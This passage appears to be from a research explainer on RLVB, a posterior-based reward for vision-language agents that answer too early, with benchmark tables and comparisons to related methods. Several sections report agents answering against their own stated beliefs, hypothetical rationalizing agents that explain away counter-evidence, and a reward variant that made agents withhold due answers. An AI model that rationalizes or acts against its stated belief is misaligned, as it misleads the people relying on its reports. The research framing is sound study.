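where Δ is the value of the best answer minus the value of the best step. Here Δ is −0.673, so *p* is about 0.12%. The two cups are equally good answers and get 0.06% each. The logarithm of 0.06% is −7.42, which is the score for guessing. The two useful lifts are equally good too, and RLVB credits each of them with the full remaining 99.88%, so their score is almost zero.

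The teacher also uses this calculation to decide when to stop. If one more lift would settle the question, the teacher favors answering only when the best answer is more than 98% likely. In training, the calculation includes how often the agent names the most likely answer, so the teacher waits longer for an agent that often misreads its evidence.

Guessing early is far more expensive than waiting. On the same scale, one step of delay costs about 0.2. (Sin and colleagues say this is also the cost of an extra step once the evidence is complete. But a special rule in their supplement makes the teacher certain to answer at that point, which would make the extra step very expensive.)

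RLVB then samples several turns from the same point in an episode and reinforces those that score above average. The belief line does not count toward the reward, but the update reinforces the whole turn, including that line.

### Fewer early answers

Sin and colleagues trained three vision-language models, two with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, on seven tasks called HiddenGames. They tested the models on 756 new games from these tasks and on two benchmarks not used in training. In Pro-Worlds, the agent moves a small window over a large picture up to 35 times before picking one of eight or ten answers. In the other benchmark, from *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), a robot searches, inspects and tests objects in simulated kitchens. The *RoboQuest* benchmark has no exact posterior, and they used a text version of it in which scripts carry out the robot's movements.

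An answer counts as premature if the most likely answer has a probability below 95% or, on RoboQuest, if the agent hasn't yet seen everything the task requires. The table gives average accuracy over all models and benchmarks and the range across models for premature answers.

| Training | Accuracy | Share of answers that were premature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 76–87% |
| None, with a belief line | 29.4% | 66–87% |
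| Outcome reward (GRPO) | 24.6% | 73–89% |
| Outcome reward, and a judge that scores beliefs | 33.5% | 56–83% |
| RLVB | 42.7% | 44–46% |

The outcome reward left both figures roughly unchanged, while RLVB clearly improved them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because RLVB also compares single turns where GRPO compares whole episodes, has the agent state its beliefs, and mixes some of the teacher's actions into the training episodes. Copying the teacher's actions can't explain much of the gain, since models that learned only by imitating them averaged 28.0%. In the version with a judge, the judge scored only the beliefs, so the decision to stop still depended on the outcome reward.

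*ECHO* (2026) reports a similar advantage from rewarding each question by how it changes the posterior. An agent trained this way resolved 70.1% of episodes, far more than one trained with GRPO on whole episodes.

The limit on reasoning length wasn't why the untrained models answered early. When Sin and colleagues doubled it to 16,384 tokens, accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +2.6 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Asking the models to check their evidence before answering improved scores by 6 to 11 points on RoboQuest, but hardly at all on the other benchmarks. On the three tabletop tasks, which include the cups, the untrained models gathered more evidence after only 2% to 17% of these requests and repeated their answer after the rest.

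Much stronger models also stop too early. Liu and colleagues tested five of them on the full version of RoboQuest, where the model controls the robot's movements itself, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 23% of episodes. In the three models they analyzed, 43% to 46% of failures happened because the model never looked for the evidence, though the hiding place had usually been in view at least five times. In a task about finding an odd parcel by weighing, models put 71% to 84% of the parcels they wrongly chose into the box before any weighing could have shown whether those parcels were odd.

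### Answers against the stated belief

The untrained models often answered while their own belief lines still named several possible answers. Sin and colleagues found that, on turns where the evidence was insufficient and the line named several answers, these models answered anyway 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and task, compared with 0.1% to 2.2% after RLVB. The 3% figure is a little misleading because it comes from Pro-Worlds, where an episode has many turns but only one answer. There, 57% to 91% of the untrained models' answers came with a line that still named several possibilities.

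The models don't seem to have closed this gap by changing the line to match the guess, such as writing "cup 4" whenever they were about to guess cup 4, which would be close to rationalization. On the tabletop tasks, premature answers with a line naming a single answer fell from about 1,070 to about 400 across the three models. When trained and untrained models reached the same situation with several answers still possible, the trained ones named a single answer less often.

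Sin and colleagues conclude that the trained agent acts on its belief. In their figures, the line stating that belief and the agent's action agree more often, but this could also happen if both came from the same internal state and the line had no influence. Changing the line and watching the next action would test this. Still, the trained agents' decisions on the tabletop tasks closely matched what they wrote, whether or not the evidence supported it. When the line named a single answer, they answered 78.5% of the time if the evidence was insufficient and 78.6% if it was sufficient.

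### No better at searching or reading

Sin and colleagues separated the gain in accuracy from answering with more evidence from the gain from answering better with the same evidence. Almost all of the improvement came from waiting for more evidence.

| Benchmark | More evidence | Same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames | +26.7 points | −8.5 points |
| Pro-Worlds | +15.8 points | −2.8 points |
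| RoboQuest | +31.8 points | +0.3 points |

The trained agents didn't choose more informative steps than the untrained ones. Starting from the same situations in HiddenGames, an untrained agent's next step raised the probability of the correct answer by 15.6 points on average, and a trained agent's by 14.8. On Pro-Worlds, both figures were 1.5. The trained agents had little incentive to search better, because a useless step reduced their reward so little.

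The trained agents' belief lines were also no more accurate overall. On HiddenGames, the share of lines that named exactly the remaining answers fell for two models and rose for the third, mainly because that model wrote fewer unreadable lines. On Pro-Worlds, the share fell for all three. This is partly because only the trained agents reached the later, harder situations. In situations that both kinds of agent reached, the trained agents' lines were exact more often.

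Agents still sometimes answer wrongly after seeing sufficient evidence. In one game, the agent had to find an orange cylinder hidden under one of five cups. It lifted cups 1 to 3, correctly ruling out each one, and then lifted cup 4, which hid the cylinder. It mistook the color for yellow, wrote that only cup 5 was possible, and answered cup 5. Across all three benchmarks, such errors rose from 2–4% of episodes to 10–15%, largely because agents obtained sufficient evidence more often.

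The trained agents also tended to check an answer they had already named. On the cups task, one model took 48 steps after naming a single cup and lifted that cup in 46 of them. On the tabletop tasks, when the model named a wrong answer in one line, it named the same wrong answer in the next line 66% of the time.

A reward that penalizes guessing much more than waiting can also make an agent withhold answers it should give. In a variant that collected new games before every update, the agent gave no answer in half of the HiddenGames episodes where it should have answered. In 55 of 100 games about finding a slippery block, it never answered even though the evidence had left only one possibility.

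### Confidence that matches the evidence

Rewarding confidence that matches the evidence is different from rewarding confidence alone. Suppose that with cups 2 and 4 left, the agent raises its belief in cup 4 from 50% to 90% without lifting anything, and then answers cup 4. A reward for the agent's belief in its own answer increases wherever the cylinder is. A reward for the log probability of the correct answer, like PACR's, discourages such jumps on average, just as it discourages guessing on hard problems. A judge that counts true claims neither encourages nor discourages them on average, because naming one cup earns an average of 1/2, the same as naming both.

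A judge that sees the truth can therefore still be useful, depending on how it scores uncertainty. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used such a judge to train agents to express their confidence in claims about a text game with words such as "probable". With a 3-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 72.8% accuracy on three games, 14.5 percentage points above an agent trained only on success. The average squared error of the agent's stated beliefs fell from 0.40 to 0.28 as evidence came in. Calling every claim 50% likely would have given a lower error of 0.25, but Singh and colleagues counted "unknown" as a probability of zero, which may have inflated the agent's error.

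Even a score based on the exact posterior doesn't help much if it applies only to what the agent writes. When Sin and colleagues rewarded one model only for its belief line, accuracy on HiddenGames was no better than before training, and accuracy on RoboQuest fell from 34.0% to 19.7%. Adding this score to the usual one made the line exact 57% of the time on HiddenGames, instead of 39%. But the agent also relied more on inaccurate lines. When the line named a single answer too soon, the agent answered immediately 95% of the time, compared with 44% without the added score.

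An outcome reward can also make an agent's answers depend less on the evidence. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, tested this with an agent that questions a simulated patient before choosing an answer to a medical question. They replaced all the patient's replies with "Unknown". Before outcome training, this lowered accuracy from 41.25% to 30.50%. After training, the same change lowered accuracy only from 61.00% to 55.50%, and the agent kept to its first judgment more often.

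The CoVo study lacks this kind of before-and-after test. The agent became more accurate while depending less on the replies it received, without any reward for early belief. It may have become better at using the initial case description, so the result doesn't show that it ignored useful replies. Zou and colleagues then gave extra reward for questions that brought out new facts and, in some versions, also for updates that raised belief in the correct answer. This improved on ordinary training in 27 of 28 comparisons. Rewarding rising belief may therefore be safer when the rise has to follow new information.

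### Why mathematics is different

In mathematics, no new evidence arrives while the model reasons. The question about multiples of 3 and 5 already determines the answer, 467, so the exact posterior gives it a probability of 1 before the model writes anything. A posterior teacher would answer immediately, and RLVB would treat all reasoning as delay and become a reward for early belief in the correct answer. To use the idea on mathematics, researchers would need to know how sure a reasoner with limited computation *should* be at each point, which the exact posterior doesn't provide.

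They can estimate a substitute. *CaRT* (2025) trains agents to decide when to stop asking questions, using how often the model would succeed if it stopped at each point. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) treats the exact belief over free-text answers as impossible to compute, so it samples answers and groups those with the same meaning. A success rate measures what the model can do at that point, which may be less than the evidence allows. Agreement among sampled answers is a riskier measure, because a model that repeats the same mistake looks certain.

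An agent can also stop too early without rationalizing. If it writes "cups 2 and 4" and then answers cup 4, it has guessed, but its text doesn't defend the guess. Another agent could rationalize even after gathering all the evidence, by choosing cup 4 at the start, lifting every other cup, and explaining away anything that counted against its choice. If cup 4 turned out to be right, RLVB would give this agent the same reward as one that had used the evidence, since the reward depends only on the actions and on what the cups revealed. Researchers could tell these two agents apart by moving the cylinder to another cup and seeing whether the answer changes.
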